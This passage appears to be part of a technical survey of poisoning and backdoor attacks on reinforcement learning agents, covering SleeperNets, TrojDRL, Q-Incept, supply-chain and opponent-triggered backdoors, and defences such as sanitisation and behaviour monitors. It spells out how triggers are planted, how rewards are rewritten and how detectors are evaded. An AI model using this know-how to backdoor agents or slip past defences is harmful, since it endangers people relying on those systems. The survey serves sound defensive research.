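The tests covered three simulated robots and a driving simulator, with four learning algorithms. Poisoning 1% of the data cut the average reward by 83%. The reward fell by 90% when the attacker formed the clusters from the internal features of an agent it had trained itself. For CQL, a widely used offline algorithm, the reward on a walking robot fell from 3,132 to 438. An attacker that could see only 1% of that dataset still cut the reward by 70%. Altering the rare sequences did more harm than deleting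 them.

GradCon, an anomaly detector, failed to find the altered records. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 12.5% on poisoned data and 12.0% on clean data. On other datasets, its F1 score exceeds 87%.

### Misjudging a policy before its release

Hospitals and banks often want to know how good a policy is before they use it. Off-policy evaluation estimates this from records of some other policy's decisions. *Data Poisoning Attacks on Off-Policy Policy Evaluation Methods* (Lobo, Singh and colleagues, 2024) studies an attacker who falsifies that estimate so that people who rely on it reject a good policy or approve a bad one.

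Many evaluation methods use importance sampling, which gives more weight to recorded episodes that the new policy would have been more likely to produce than the old one. To calculate an episode's weight, the evaluator divides the new policy's probability of each recorded action by the old policy's, then multiplies the ratios together. If the new policy always takes the recorded action and the old one took it half the time, an episode of ten steps has a weight of $2^{10}$, or 1,024. The evaluator often has to estimate the old policy's probabilities from the same records. If false records lower the estimate from 0.5 to 0.4, the weight rises to about 9,500.

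Finding the most harmful records exactly would mean testing every possible subset. Lobo and colleagues instead compute each record's influence, the statistical term for how fast the final estimate changes with that record. The attacker then alters the most influential records as far as its limit allows. The attacker needs access to the data, the policy under evaluation and the details of the method. Lobo and colleagues consider this realistic in healthcare because developers often publish models for outside checking.

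With 3–5% of the recorded states altered, evaluations of the optimal policy were off by more than 340% in a simulated HIV treatment task and more than 100% in a task where a car has to climb a hill. Of the five evaluation methods tested, the two most resistant both divide by the sum of the weights, so one inflated weight also enlarges the divisor. This division doesn't guarantee resistance, since a third method that uses it was among the most fragile. That third method also relies on estimated Q-values, and the method that supplies them was fragile too.

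### How much a false fraction must cost

Defences designed for online learners give weaker guarantees offline. In *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) let an attacker inspect a dataset of $N$ records and replace any fraction $\varepsilon$ of them. They prove that no learner can guarantee a gap smaller than order $dH\varepsilon$ between its policy and the best one, where $d$ is the number of features and $H$ is the episode length. In the tabular case, $d$ is the number of state-action pairs.

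With 20 states and five actions there are 100 state-action pairs, so at least one has 1% of the records or fewer. An attacker who controls 0.1% of the dataset can falsify a tenth of that pair's records and raise its average reward from 0.5 to 0.6. If the alternative has an average reward of 0.55, the learner cannot tell whether the pair's true average is 0.5 or 0.6, and either choice loses 0.05 in one of those cases. An attacker who controls 1% can replace every record of the pair. The factor $d$ in the lower bound for fixed datasets remains even if the attacker changes only rewards, but it does not appear in the corresponding bound for online learners.

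Zhang and colleagues' algorithm, R-LSVI, works backwards from the last step of an episode and fits a linear function to the Q-values, using a regression method that resists false data. If the dataset covers everything, nothing more is necessary. Let $\xi$ measure coverage; in a table it is the share of records belonging to the rarest pair. With unlimited data, the learned policy falls short of the best by at most order

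$$\frac{H^3\varepsilon}{\xi}.$$

Since $\xi$ is at most $1/d$, this is at best $dH^3\varepsilon$, which exceeds the lower bound by a factor of $H^2$. The learner does not need to know $\varepsilon$ here.

Real datasets usually have little or no data for some state-action pairs. In that case, R-LSVI subtracts a penalty from each action's Q-value, and the penalty is larger where data are scarce. In the tabular case, the penalty is about $H\sqrt{\varepsilon/\nu}$, where $\nu$ is the pair's share of the records. With unlimited data, the learned policy falls short of any policy that visits no pair more than $\kappa$ times as often as the dataset does by at most order $H^2 d\sqrt{\kappa\varepsilon}$. This bound is weak for small amounts of corruption because the square root turns $\varepsilon = 0.0001$ into 0.01.

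### Why the learner has to know the fraction

The penalty depends on $\varepsilon$, and Zhang and colleagues prove that this is unavoidable when coverage is incomplete. Suppose a log has 10,000 records from a two-armed bandit. Arm 1 appears 100 times, always with a reward of 1, and arm 2 appears 9,900 times, with an average reward of 0.5. The data would be identical if the log were genuine or if arm 1 always gave a reward of 0 and an attacker had rewritten its 100 records.

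A learner that does well on every clean dataset has to choose arm 1, and loses 0.5 per round if the log is false. A learner designed for up to 1% false records can choose arm 2. If arm 1 really was better, this learner also loses 0.5 per round, but without violating its guarantee. Arm 1 made up only 1% of the data, so $\kappa$ is 100, $\kappa\varepsilon$ is 1 and the bound is vacuous. An online learner avoids this problem by trying both arms equally often, so an attacker who controls 1% of the rounds can falsify at most 2% of either arm's rewards.

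Later work improved the dependence on corruption without removing this requirement. *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (Ye, Yang and colleagues, 2023) adapts He and colleagues' method for linear bandits, which gives uncertain observations less weight. For linear MDPs with $d$ features, total corruption $\zeta$ over $n$ episodes adds an error of order $d\zeta/n$, which matches the lower bound. With ten features, 10,000 episodes and $\zeta = 100$, that is 0.1 before constants. The data need to cover only one good policy, but the learner must know $\zeta$.

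### Methods for neural networks

Yang, Zhong and colleagues (2023) tested existing deep learning algorithms on corrupted data in *Towards Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning under Diverse Data Corruption*. They chose 30% of the records at random and added noise of one standard deviation to the states, actions, rewards or next states. EDAC and MSG, two leading algorithms that penalise uncertain Q-values, lost much of their performance. Behaviour cloning lost only 0.4% on average, but it ignores rewards and so cannot improve on the behaviour in the data.

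Implicit Q-learning (IQL) was a good compromise. It estimates Q-values and state values from the actions in the dataset, then imitates those actions with weights $\exp(\beta(Q(s,a) - V(s)))$. With $\beta = 1$, an action whose Q-value is 1 above $V(s)$ gets about seven times the weight of one whose Q-value is 1 below. IQL resisted false states, actions and rewards but not false next states, and ablation tests suggested that the imitation step was the main reason for its resistance.

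Yang and colleagues also prove that corruption of total size $\zeta$ in $N$ records costs IQL at most

$$\frac{2R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{M\zeta}{N}},$$

besides the ordinary error of imitation. $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward and $M$ measures coverage. The proof assumes that IQL has already found the correct state values. The bound shrinks to zero if $\zeta$ grows more slowly than $N$, but it is loose. With $\gamma = 0.99$, it falls below the largest possible total reward only if $M\zeta/N$ is less than 0.000025.

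False next states are harder to handle because they produce a few extremely wrong targets for the Q-values. Robust IQL (RIQL) therefore replaces the squared error with the Huber loss, which is quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones. If the switch to linear is at 1, an error of 10 moves the estimate no more than an error of 1. RIQL also rescales the states to a common range. IQL takes the lower of two Q-estimates, which sometimes made training unstable, so RIQL takes a chosen quantile from a larger group. Yang and colleagues report that RIQL performed well under all four types of corruption.

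Random noise is a weak test of a defence, though. Behaviour cloning's performance barely fell when Yang and colleagues randomly disturbed 30% of the data, but it lost between 67% and 89% of its reward when Zhou and colleagues made small changes to 1% of the data, without using learned features. Careful targeting could explain part of the difference. Zhou and colleagues' theory does not explain it, because it concerns errors in Q-values, which behaviour cloning does not use. Their main experiments did not include IQL or RIQL, so it is unknown whether RIQL would withstand their attack.

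*Robust Policy Expansion for Offline-to-Online RL under Diverse Data Corruption* (2025) extends RIQL's setting to learners that train offline and then continue in the real environment. States, actions, rewards and next states can be corrupted in both stages. The paper builds on policy expansion, a method that keeps the offline policy alongside a new one and chooses between their proposed actions by estimated value. Corrupted data can distort these estimates and so affect which action is chosen.

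## Backdoors planted during deep reinforcement learning

Unlike the attacks on offline datasets, a backdoor changes an agent's behavior only when its trigger appears. Rathbun and colleagues tested their backdoor attack, SleeperNets, in a simulator where a car on a motorway has to move left to make room for a joining vehicle. Whenever a small checkerboard appeared in its image of the road, the poisoned car merged right, which can cause a crash. Without the checkerboard, it drove almost as well as a car trained on clean data.

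The attacker wants the agent to obey the trigger and to perform normally without it, and researchers measure these two aims separately. The attack success rate is the probability that the agent takes the target action when it sees the trigger. Rathbun and colleagues calculate it by recording ordinary episodes and adding the trigger to every observation. The retained return is the agent's total reward without the trigger, divided by the total reward of a cleanly trained agent.

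SleeperNets and the earlier attack it improves on both use what *BehaviorGuard* (2026) calls an instant trigger, which appears in a single step. A trigger made up of an opponent's moves unfolds over several steps.

### A fixed reward for obeying

*TrojDRL* (Kiourti, Wardega and colleagues, 2019) planted backdoors in agents that were learning Atari video games. The trigger was a 3×3 patch of pixels in the upper left corner of the screen. In the weaker version of the attack, the attacker controls only the observations and rewards, for example because they built the training environment. At regular intervals, they add the patch to the screen, let the agent act, and replace the reward with +1 if the agent took the target action and −1 if it did not. In the stronger version, the attacker runs the training on the victim's behalf and also chooses the action on poisoned steps. They alternate between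 the target action and other actions, so the agent is certain to experience both.

The penalty matters because the learning algorithm, an actor-critic method, reinforces an action according to its advantage, $Q(s,a) - V(s)$. If every action earned +1 when the patch was present, $V$ would also be 1 and no action would have an advantage. With the penalty, if the agent takes the target action a quarter of the time and we ignore later rewards, $V$ is $0.25 - 0.75 = -0.5$. The target action then has an advantage of 1.5 and the others have −0.5, so the agent learns to take the target action when the patch is present.

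Kiourti and colleagues needed to poison only 20,000 of 80 million training steps, or 0.025%. With the patch on screen, the backdoored agents took the target action 99–100% of the time. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle, they lost a life after 20 to 26 steps on average, about the time between two bounces. A normal agent shown the patch lasted 723 steps. Without the patch, the backdoored agents lasted 621 to 741 steps and the normal agent lasted 613.

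Later tests of TrojDRL had mixed results. In *Beyond Training-time Poisoning*, Vyas, Caron and colleagues (2025) measured success rates of 99–100% on three games but only 27–33% on Breakout, Q\*bert and Space Invaders. Breakout has four actions, so 27% is close to chance. Rathbun and colleagues trained their agents with a different algorithm, PPO, and reached 98.5% on Breakout with the same rewards of +1 and −1. The attack's success therefore depends heavily on the training set-up.

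### Why a fixed reward can fail

*Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (Rathbun, Oprea and Amato, 2024) gives a simple environment in which TrojDRL's rewards are too small to plant the backdoor. In the starting state, the "prosper" action leads to a reward of 1 at every later step, while the target action ends the episode with no reward. With a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.9, prospering is worth $0.9 + 0.81 + \dots = 9$. When the trigger is present, the attacker sets the immediate reward to 1 for the target action and −1 for prospering. The target action is then worth 1 and prospering is worth $-1 + 9 = 8$, so the agent ignores the trigger.

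Larger rewards from the attacker would help here. If they are 5 and −5, the target is worth 5 and prospering is worth 4. But the size needed depends on the environment. With a discount factor of 0.99, prospering is worth 99 before the attacker's reward is added, so the attacker's rewards have to exceed 49.5 in magnitude.

In the SleeperNets paper, Rathbun and colleagues prove that for any fixed payment $c$ there is an environment where the attack fails. They use an example in which the attacker's own payments work against it. The target action again ends the episode, while another action leads to a state where the agent stays forever. Whenever the trigger appears in that state, the agent can earn $c$ by obeying. Suppose there are no genuine rewards and the trigger appears on a fraction $\beta$ of steps. The two actions in the starting state are then worth

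$$\text{target: } c, \qquad \text{other: } -c + \frac{\beta\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,c.$$

Raising $c$ multiplies both values by the same factor, so it cannot change which is larger. The agent disobeys whenever $\beta\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ exceeds 2.

Fixed poisoned rewards can also change how the agent behaves when there is no trigger. In another example from the paper, two routes lead to the same final reward of $c$, but one is a step longer. The extra step gives the agent another chance to meet the trigger and earn $c$, which adds about $\beta c$ to its expected return, while the delay reduces that return by about $(1-\gamma)c$. If $\beta$ is larger than $1-\gamma$, the agent learns to take the longer route.

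With a poisoning rate of 0.5%, the agent in the earlier example disobeys only if the discount factor is above 0.9975, and takes the longer route only if the discount factor is above 0.995. The proof therefore shows that large fixed rewards can fail, but not that they usually do.

### Rewards that cancel the future

SleeperNets replaces the fixed payment with one that depends on how much the agent expects to earn later. If $V$ is the value function of the agent's current policy and $\bar s'$ is the state $s'$ without the trigger, the poisoned reward is

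$$R'(s,a,s') = \begin{cases} \mathbb{1}[a = a^+] - \gamma V(s') & \text{if } s \text{ contains the trigger,}\\ R(s,a,\bar s') - \gamma V(s') + \gamma V(\bar s') & \text{if only } s' \text{ contains it,}\\ R(s,a,s') & \text{if neither does.}\end{cases}$$

The term $\mathbb{1}[a = a^+]$ is 1 if the agent takes the target action $a^+$ and 0 otherwise.

In the example with a discount factor of 0.9, prospering in the triggered starting state now earns an immediate reward of −9 and later rewards worth +9, for a total of zero. The target action earns 1 and has no later rewards, so it is better. The same calculation works for any discount factor because the attacker always subtracts exactly what the agent would gain later.

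The middle line of the formula preserves the agent's ordinary behaviour. An agent that obeys the trigger values the triggered starting state at 1 instead of its true value of 9, so any action that led there would look worse by $0.9 \times (9 - 1) = 7.2$. The attacker compensates by adding 7.2 to the reward of the preceding step.

Rathbun and colleagues prove that under these rewards, a policy's value in a triggered state equals the probability that it takes the attacker's target action, and its value in every ordinary state is unchanged by the poisoning. The best policy in the poisoned environment therefore always takes the target action when the trigger is present and also performs the original task as well as possible. The proof assumes that the trigger never occurs naturally and that the learner finds the best policy.

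A real attacker does not know $V$ and has to estimate it. Of the two ways to plant a backdoor that *Angel or Demon* (2026) describes, TrojDRL disturbs the agent as it acts, while SleeperNets tampers with its stored experience. After each episode, the SleeperNets attacker takes three steps:

1. Pick a random fraction $\beta$ of the recorded steps and add the trigger to their observations.
2. Estimate the value of each relevant state by adding up the discounted rewards that followed it in the record.
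3. Replace the reward of each chosen step and adjust the reward before it.

The agent never sees the trigger while it is acting, so all its actions during training are responses to the task. Two settings control the size of the changes. The constant $c$ scales the reward for taking the attacker's chosen action, and $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets the fraction of the estimated future reward that the attacker cancels.

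### Results against earlier attacks

Rathbun and colleagues trained PPO agents in six environments and averaged the results over three runs. Besides TrojDRL, they tested BadRL, an attack by Cui and colleagues that poisons only the states where the target action would do the most harm. Like TrojDRL, BadRL uses fixed poisoned rewards, but its attacker needs full access to the environment to find those states. Each table cell gives the attack success rate, followed by the retained return.

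| Environment | Maximum poisoning rate | SleeperNets | TrojDRL | BadRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 0.03% | 100% / 100% | 99.8% / 97.7% | 99.3% / 84.4% |
| Q\*bert | 0.03% | 100% / 100% | 98.4% / 100% | 47.2% / 100% |
| Car Racing | 0.5% | 100% / 97.0% | 73.0% / 26.6% | 44.1% / 98.1% |
| Highway Merge | 0.5% | 100% / 99.0% | 57.2% / 91.4% | 0.2% / 100% |
| Safety Car (robot navigation) | 0.5% | 100% / 96.5% | 86.7% / 81.3% | 70.6% / 83.6% |
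| Bitcoin trading | 0.005% | 100% / 100% | 97.5% / 100% | 38.8% / 100% |

TrojDRL did nearly as well as SleeperNets on the Atari games, where researchers had first tested it, but much worse on some other tasks. BadRL did worst on Highway Merge because merging right is very harmful in only a few states there, so the attacker rarely poisoned anything.

The comparison favours SleeperNets in some respects. The tests used weaker versions of TrojDRL and BadRL than their designers had proposed, to give all the attackers similar access. In these versions, TrojDRL could not choose the agent's actions, and BadRL used a hand-made trigger instead of an optimised one. Results also varied widely between runs, and the standard deviation of TrojDRL's success rate on Car Racing was 47 percentage points.

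Further tests separated the effects of the two changes, editing after the episode and cancelling future reward. On Car Racing with $c = 10$, SleeperNets succeeded 22% of the time with $\alpha = 0$, which fixes the reward for obeying as in TrojDRL, 74% with $\alpha = 0.5$ and 100% with $\alpha = 1$. On Highway Merge with $c = 40$, it reached 100% even with $\alpha = 0$, while TrojDRL reached 57% with the same rewards for obeying. Rathbun and colleagues attribute that advantage to editing after the episode.

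An attacker can also stop poisoning whenever the agent obeys the trigger every time. This reduced the poisoning rate of SleeperNets to 0.001% of steps on Breakout and 0.0006% on Bitcoin trading.

### Staying within the normal range of rewards

Rathbun and colleagues acknowledge that the altered rewards in SleeperNets can be arbitrarily large, which may make the attack easier to detect. In the example, the attack gives a reward of −9 in an environment whose genuine rewards are 0 or 1. With a discount factor of 0.99, that reward would be −99. In tests on Q\*bert, where genuine rewards lie between 0 and 1, SleeperNets and TrojDRL produced rewards as high as 6 and as low as −5.

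A victim can detect this by flagging any reward outside the environment's possible range, a check that never flags a genuine reward. Many training programs also clip rewards to a fixed range, often for reasons unrelated to attacks, and this can be enough to stop the backdoor. In the example, clipping changes the reward for prospering from −9 to 0, so prospering is worth 9 and the target action only 1.

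*Adversarial Inception*, by Rathbun and colleagues, shows how an attacker can succeed while keeping rewards within their normal range. The attacker searches the stored episode for a step where the agent acted well, adds the trigger to that observation and changes the recorded action to the target action. In the example, the record now shows that the agent saw the trigger, took the target action and then prospered. If the attacker also raises the reward for that step to 1, the target action appears to be worth $1 + 9 = 10$, against 9 for prospering. When the agent later sees the trigger, it takes the target action, and the episode ends with no reward.

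Forcing the agent to take the target action during training, as in the stronger version of TrojDRL, does not have this effect, because the agent would experience the action's real consequence, the end of the episode. Inception works because the learner credits the target action with the results of a different action.

The paper proves that if the attacker always substitutes the outcome of the best available action, the target action is best in every triggered state, and the best policy for the ordinary task does not change. The practical version, Q-Incept, estimates which actions were good using its own Q-network, trained on the agent's genuine experience. It mostly alters steps where the agent did unusually well or badly. For good steps, the attacker records the target action and the highest reward seen so far. For bad steps, it leaves the action unchanged and records the lowest reward,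 so the agent also learns to associate ignoring the trigger with low reward.

The next table gives attack success rates, averaged over five training runs, when all three attackers had to keep their rewards within the range of the genuine ones.

| Environment | Poisoning rate | Q-Incept | SleeperNets | TrojDRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q\*bert | 0.3% | 100% | 55.6% | 22.5% |
| Frogger | 0.3% | 100% | 0% | 4.4% |
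| Pacman | 0.3% | 100% | 11.3% | 13.5% |
| Breakout | 0.1% | 100% | 100% | 99.3% |
| CAGE-2 (network defence) | 1% | 93.2% | 0.1% | 5.6% |
| Highway Merge | 10% | 61.6% | 1.5% | 1.2% |
| Safety Car | 0.1% | 100% | 87.0% | 54.0% |

The limit on rewards made a very large difference on Highway Merge, where SleeperNets had succeeded every time at a poisoning rate of 0.5%. Genuine rewards there are always positive, so an attacker cannot penalise disobedience under the limit, and a crash ends the episode. Breakout is easy to poison because standing still for a few steps usually does no harm. Agents poisoned by Q-Incept mostly earned about as much return as those poisoned by the other attacks, though on Pacman they scored 583 against about 670. When Rathbun and colleagues left out action relabelling on CAGE-2, the success rate fell below 5%.

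Relabelling leaves the stored record inconsistent with what the agent did. Comparing the record with a separate log of executed actions would reveal the difference, unless the attacker could edit that log too.

### Backdoors in libraries and simulators

Vyas and colleagues think earlier attacks require unrealistic access to the training process, including breaking into secure training systems and altering private code. They propose an easier route through the free software that most developers use without inspecting it.

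The first attack Vyas and colleagues describe, TrojanentRL, hides in the rollout buffer, the component that stores an agent's recent experience for the next update. The attacker publishes a version of this component that detects a white patch in the corner of the image and alters the rewards. Every agent trained with it acquires the backdoor, including a new network trained from scratch. Vyas and colleagues conclude that the attack withstands all defences based on retraining. This follows from their assumption that the defender keeps the infected software. Replacing the buffer before retraining would remove the source of the poison.

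The poisoning method and results are similar to TrojDRL's. The success rate was 97–100% on Pong, Seaquest and Beam Rider but 23–31% on Breakout, Q\*bert and Space Invaders. Even where the success rate was low, agents could lose much of their reward when the trigger appeared. On Q\*bert, the reward fell by 71%.

In their other attack, InfrectroRL, the attacker edits a finished network and uploads it under a name similar to the original's. The attacker selects one neuron in each layer, makes the first respond only to the trigger's pixels and strengthens the connections from it through the others to the target action. This takes minutes of computing, requires no training data and succeeded at least 99% of the time on all six games. Checks on the training process cannot find the backdoor because the attacker adds it after training.

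An attacker can also control the simulator. *Beware Untrusted Simulators* (2026) describes backdoors that a simulator can plant without changing any rewards, so checking rewards would not find them either. *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* (2026) addresses the problem of showing the trigger to a physical robot. Its attack uses a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to produce printable patterns, and poisons the steps where the choice of action matters most. In tests on a real TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot, it outperformed earlier attacks.

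### Finding or removing the backdoor

Many defences come from image classification. Kiourti and colleagues tested activation clustering, which groups training examples by the network activity they produce and is meant to separate poisoned examples from clean ones. No separate group formed when 0.025% of the data was poisoned. Even at 10%, the method grouped poisoned examples with clean ones unless the researchers set it to form three groups instead of two, which a real defender would have no reason to do. Another method, Neural Cleanse, is meant to reconstruct a trigger for each action. It found something close to the real patch when the attacker had chosen a single target action, but failed when the trigger made the agent act at random.

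A defender can instead try to remove the trigger from each observation before the policy sees it. Bharti and colleagues proposed such a method, called sanitisation, in 2022. It applies singular value decomposition to a set of clean observations to find the main directions in which they vary, then replaces each new observation with the closest one that varies only in those directions. For example, if an observation consists of two numbers that are always equal in normal play, and a trigger changes (0.2, 0.2) to (1, 0.2), sanitisation returns (0.6, 0.6).

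The defender must choose a threshold for how many directions to keep. Keeping too many lets the trigger survive, and keeping too few removes information the agent needs. As Rathbun and colleagues describe the guarantee, there is always a threshold at which the attack rarely succeeds and the agent still performs well, if Bharti and colleagues' assumptions hold.

The small example also shows a weakness, because the sanitised observation still differs from the original (0.2, 0.2). An attacker who knows the method can sanitise the trigger in advance and train the agent to respond to what remains. When the attacker later shows the original trigger, the defence converts it into the pattern the agent has learned to respond to. On Q\*bert, sanitisation cut the success rate of an ordinary trigger to 18% while keeping the return high. Against the adapted trigger, every threshold either let the attack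 succeed or made the agent's return collapse.

*Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space* (2024) reports a simpler way to evade the defence, using a trigger that resembles something from ordinary play. Such a trigger varies in the same directions as genuine observations, so sanitisation does not filter it out. One evaded the defence in Breakout, and the paper argues that the guarantee may therefore not cover all realistic triggers.

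BIRD and SHINE are newer defences that identify the trigger and then retrain the agent. In Vyas and colleagues' tests, they worked well against TrojDRL but failed against InfrectroRL. In Pong, where scores run from −21 to 21, agents scored about 20 after either defence if they had the TrojDRL backdoor, but about −20 if they had the InfrectroRL backdoor.

Several defences from 2026 monitor the agent's behaviour during use. *BehaviorGuard* looks for shifts in how often the agent chooses each action, and *Plan2Cleanse* uses Monte Carlo planning, which simulates possible futures before acting. *PolicyGuard* fits a Gaussian process, a type of statistical model, to the agent's normal behaviour. The model is uncertain about unfamiliar behaviour, so high uncertainty at a step suggests that a trigger is active. The defender needs neither the network's parameters nor a complete episode. According to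 the paper, the method also detects hard-coded backdoors that defeat earlier defences.

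## Backdoors triggered by an opponent's actions

To use a patch as a trigger, an attacker has to alter what the agent sees after training, which an attacker who meets the agent only as another player or driver usually cannot do directly. For example, *BACKDOORL* (Wang, Javed and colleagues, 2021) notes that an attacker can drive in front of a self-driving car's camera but cannot make a landmark disappear from the image. Their attack, BackdooRL, therefore uses the attacker's own movements as the trigger. They tested it on simulated robots that race or wrestle in pairs.

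### Training an agent to lose quickly

The attacker in BackdooRL is a developer who trains a policy for a customer or offers one for download. The customer can read the code but cannot find a behaviour hidden in the policy's neural network weights.

One wrong move rarely loses a match, so for the attack to work, the victim has to keep playing badly until it loses. The attacker also wants a short trigger, because people may notice a long spell of odd movement. The victim must therefore remember the trigger after it ends. Wang and colleagues use an LSTM, a type of network with a memory that it updates at every step. This memory fades and lasts hundreds of steps at most, so it helps the attacker if the victim loses quickly.

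Standing still is a simple way to lose, but it can be slow. In a race between four-legged robots, an idle victim blocks its opponent's path. The attacker instead trains a losing policy. It fixes the opponent's policy, which turns the game into an ordinary single-agent task, and trains the agent to maximise

$$\sum_t \gamma^t\,(c - R_t), \qquad c < 0,$$

where $R_t$ is the victim's normal reward. The minus sign favours outcomes that the normal reward penalises, and the constant $c$ adds a penalty for every step that the game continues. The resulting policies lost 12% to 51% sooner than an idle agent. In a race between two-legged robots, they took 54 steps on average instead of 110.

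The attacker then writes a rule that selects the losing policy once the trigger has appeared and a normal policy otherwise. A customer could spot this rule in the code, so the attacker hides it in a network. The attacker records many games in which an agent follows the rule against an opponent that sometimes performs the trigger, then uses behaviour cloning to train an LSTM on these records. The records omit the variable that marks whether the trigger has occurred, so the network has to infer this from the opponent's movements.

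### Results in four games

The trigger was the opponent standing still for a short period, usually at the start of the game. In Sumo, the trigger came after about 60 steps, because a game counts as a tie unless the robots touch. The table gives the shares of games that the victim won and lost, and the rest were ties.

| Game | Wins, clean agent | Wins, no trigger | Wins, trigger | Losses, no trigger | Losses, trigger |
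|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run to Goal (four-legged) | 51.0% | 49.9% | 23.8% | 45.0% | 73.8% |
| Run to Goal (two-legged) | 47.4% | 47.1% | 9.9% | 52.2% | 20.8% |
| You Shall Not Pass | 49.5% | 49.9% | 17.0% | 50.1% | 83.0% |
| Sumo | 35.5% | 28.1% | 10.9% | 29.7% | 34.4% |

Wang and colleagues report that the trigger cut the victim's winning rate by 17 to 37 percentage points. The victim won 52% to 79% fewer games than it did without the trigger.

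Lowering the victim's win rate did not always raise the attacker's. In the two-legged race, 69% of triggered games were ties, and the victim lost 21% of games, compared with 52% without the trigger. An attacker who wanted to win that race would have done better not using it. In Sumo, the backdoored agent also won fewer games than a clean one when the trigger was absent, which a careful customer might notice.

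A longer trigger was usually more effective. In the four-legged race, the victim won 41% of games after a trigger of five steps, 17% after 30 steps and 5% after 100. Raising the share of recorded games that contained the trigger from 10% to 40% also lowered the victim's winning rate in that race from 44% to 26%.

Wang and colleagues also tried to remove the backdoor by training the victim on another 1,000 ordinary games. Its winning rate against the trigger rose by 7 to 15 points in three games and fell by 5 points in the two-legged race. More training changed little. They suggest that the victim doesn't unlearn its response because the trigger hardly ever appears in ordinary games.

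### An opponent that pays for obedience

BackdooRL requires control of the victim's whole training. *Fox in the Henhouse* (Liu, Cullen and colleagues, 2026) describes the Supply-Chain Backdoor attack (SCAB), which needs much less access. Developers often download trained agents for their own agents to practise against, and the attacker supplies one of these. The attacker's agent sees the game as any player would and makes only legal moves. The victim's developer chooses the learning algorithm and the network, and the attacker can neither read nor change the victim's rewards or observations.

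The supplied agent moves between four modes:

1. It plays to win, and at random moments switches to the trigger.
2. It performs the trigger by doing nothing for four steps.
3. It watches the victim's next four actions and returns to normal play if any of them differs from the target sequence. In the main experiments, the target sequence is also four steps of doing nothing.
4. If all four match, it loses on purpose until it has given away a set amount of reward, then returns to normal play.

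Suppose the two players are evenly matched in Pong, so normal play is worth 0 to the victim. Standing still for four steps loses the victim 0.3 points on average, but after the trigger the attacker gives away a full point in return. Standing still is then worth 0.7, so the victim learns to do it. Without the trigger, standing still is worth −0.3, so the victim continues to play normally. SleeperNets creates a similar incentive by editing stored rewards. With SCAB, every reward in the victim's records is genuine, so a check for altered rewards would find nothing.

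The attacker prepares all the parts before the victim's training begins. It trains ten policies against one another and keeps the best as the normal player. It trains the losing policy against opponents that try to avoid winning, so that the policy can give points away to almost any victim. In Pong, this policy dodges the ball, and in Boxing it moves its head into the other player's fist. A small network infers the victim's last action from changes on the screen with over 99.5% accuracy.

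The victim has to produce the whole target sequence by chance before it can receive the reward. Pong has three effective moves, so a victim that explores at random does nothing four times in a row after one trigger in 81 on average, and eight times in a row after one in 6,561. This fits the finding that longer target sequences were harder to teach, though they did more harm when they worked.

### How large the effect is

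Liu and colleagues report that SCAB corrupts 3% of the data, triggers the planted actions more than 90% of the time and reduces the victim's return by over 80%. They tested three Atari games and two learning algorithms, PPO and DQN. The victim's network was either an LSTM or a convolutional network (CNN) that saw only the ten latest frames. The return columns compare the victim's return against an opponent that never uses the trigger with its return against one that spends 30% of its steps on the trigger.

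| Game | Algorithm | Success rate, CNN | Return, CNN | Success rate, LSTM | Return, LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | PPO | 34.4% | 15.3 → 9.4 | 48.0% | 14.1 → 3.7 |
| Pong | DQN | 31.4% | 13.0 → 8.6 | 39.0% | 14.0 → 5.5 |
| Boxing | PPO | 35.0% | 87.6 → 57.1 | 91.3% | 82.6 → 13.1 |
| Boxing | DQN | 33.8% | 78.3 → 56.2 | 86.5% | 80.5 → 27.4 |
| Surround | PPO | 67.3% | 8.9 → 5.0 | 83.2% | 9.0 → 0.7 |
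| Surround | DQN | 53.4% | 9.2 → 5.8 | 84.4% | 9.3 → 1.3 |

The success rate exceeded 90% in only one of the twelve cases, Boxing with PPO and an LSTM. The return fell by more than 80% in three cases, all with LSTMs. For CNN victims, it fell by 28% to 44%. Liu and colleagues explain that the victim receives its reward some time after it obeys, so networks that track longer histories learn the response better. The idle opponent alone did not lower the score of a cleanly trained Pong agent, which was 19.4 with the trigger and 18.9 without it.

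The 3% figure is the probability that the attacker starts a trigger, not the share of data the attack affects. In the published pseudocode, the attacker makes this draw at every step of normal play. On that reading, it starts a trigger after about 33 steps of normal play, and trigger moves and deliberate losses together take up roughly a tenth of the game or more.

The attack can also weaken the victim's ordinary play. In Pong with PPO and a CNN, the victim's return without the trigger fell from 18.9 after clean training to 15.3 at a probability of 3% and 12.2 at 5%. Liu and colleagues argue that the attack is hard to notice because a victim's training statistics look much like those of a clean run. Their comparison across all three games used a probability of only 1%, but a developer who has never trained the agent cleanly would have no baseline to compare against.

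Another experiment trained a network to choose the best moments for triggers, so that fewer would be needed. The victim followed the triggers more than 80% of the time during training, but only 12% to 26% of the time in later Pong games. The network had learned to pick moments when following a trigger did not harm the victim, so the victim never learned to follow triggers when doing so was harmful.

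In a direct comparison on Boxing, SCAB had a success rate of 91.3% and BackdooRL had 93.6%. SCAB also worked in a four-player version of Pong and when the attacker was the victim's teammate, who punishes disobedience by playing badly. On Surround, 128,000 steps of further training against normal opponents reduced SCAB's success rate from 83.2% to 69.5%, but the victim's return still fell by 67% when the opponent used the trigger heavily.

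The supplied agent needs program code to track its score and switch between modes, which Liu and colleagues acknowledge goes slightly beyond what a plain neural network can do. A developer who reads the code could find the switch. Wang and colleagues avoided this risk by training a network to imitate their rule.

### Changing a learner's policy through its peer

An attacker who controls another agent during training can also aim to change the victim's whole policy, without any trigger. Mohammadi and colleagues call this implicit poisoning. If the other agent (the peer) picks action $a_1$ in state $s$ with probability $\pi_1(a_1 \mid s)$, the learner in effect trains in an environment with

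$$R'(s,a_2) = \sum_{a_1}\pi_1(a_1\mid s)\,R(s,a_1,a_2), \qquad P'(s'\mid s,a_2) = \sum_{a_1}\pi_1(a_1\mid s)\,P(s'\mid s,a_1,a_2).$$

By changing $\pi_1$, the attacker changes the learner's rewards and transitions, but only to weighted averages of those that the peer's existing actions produce.

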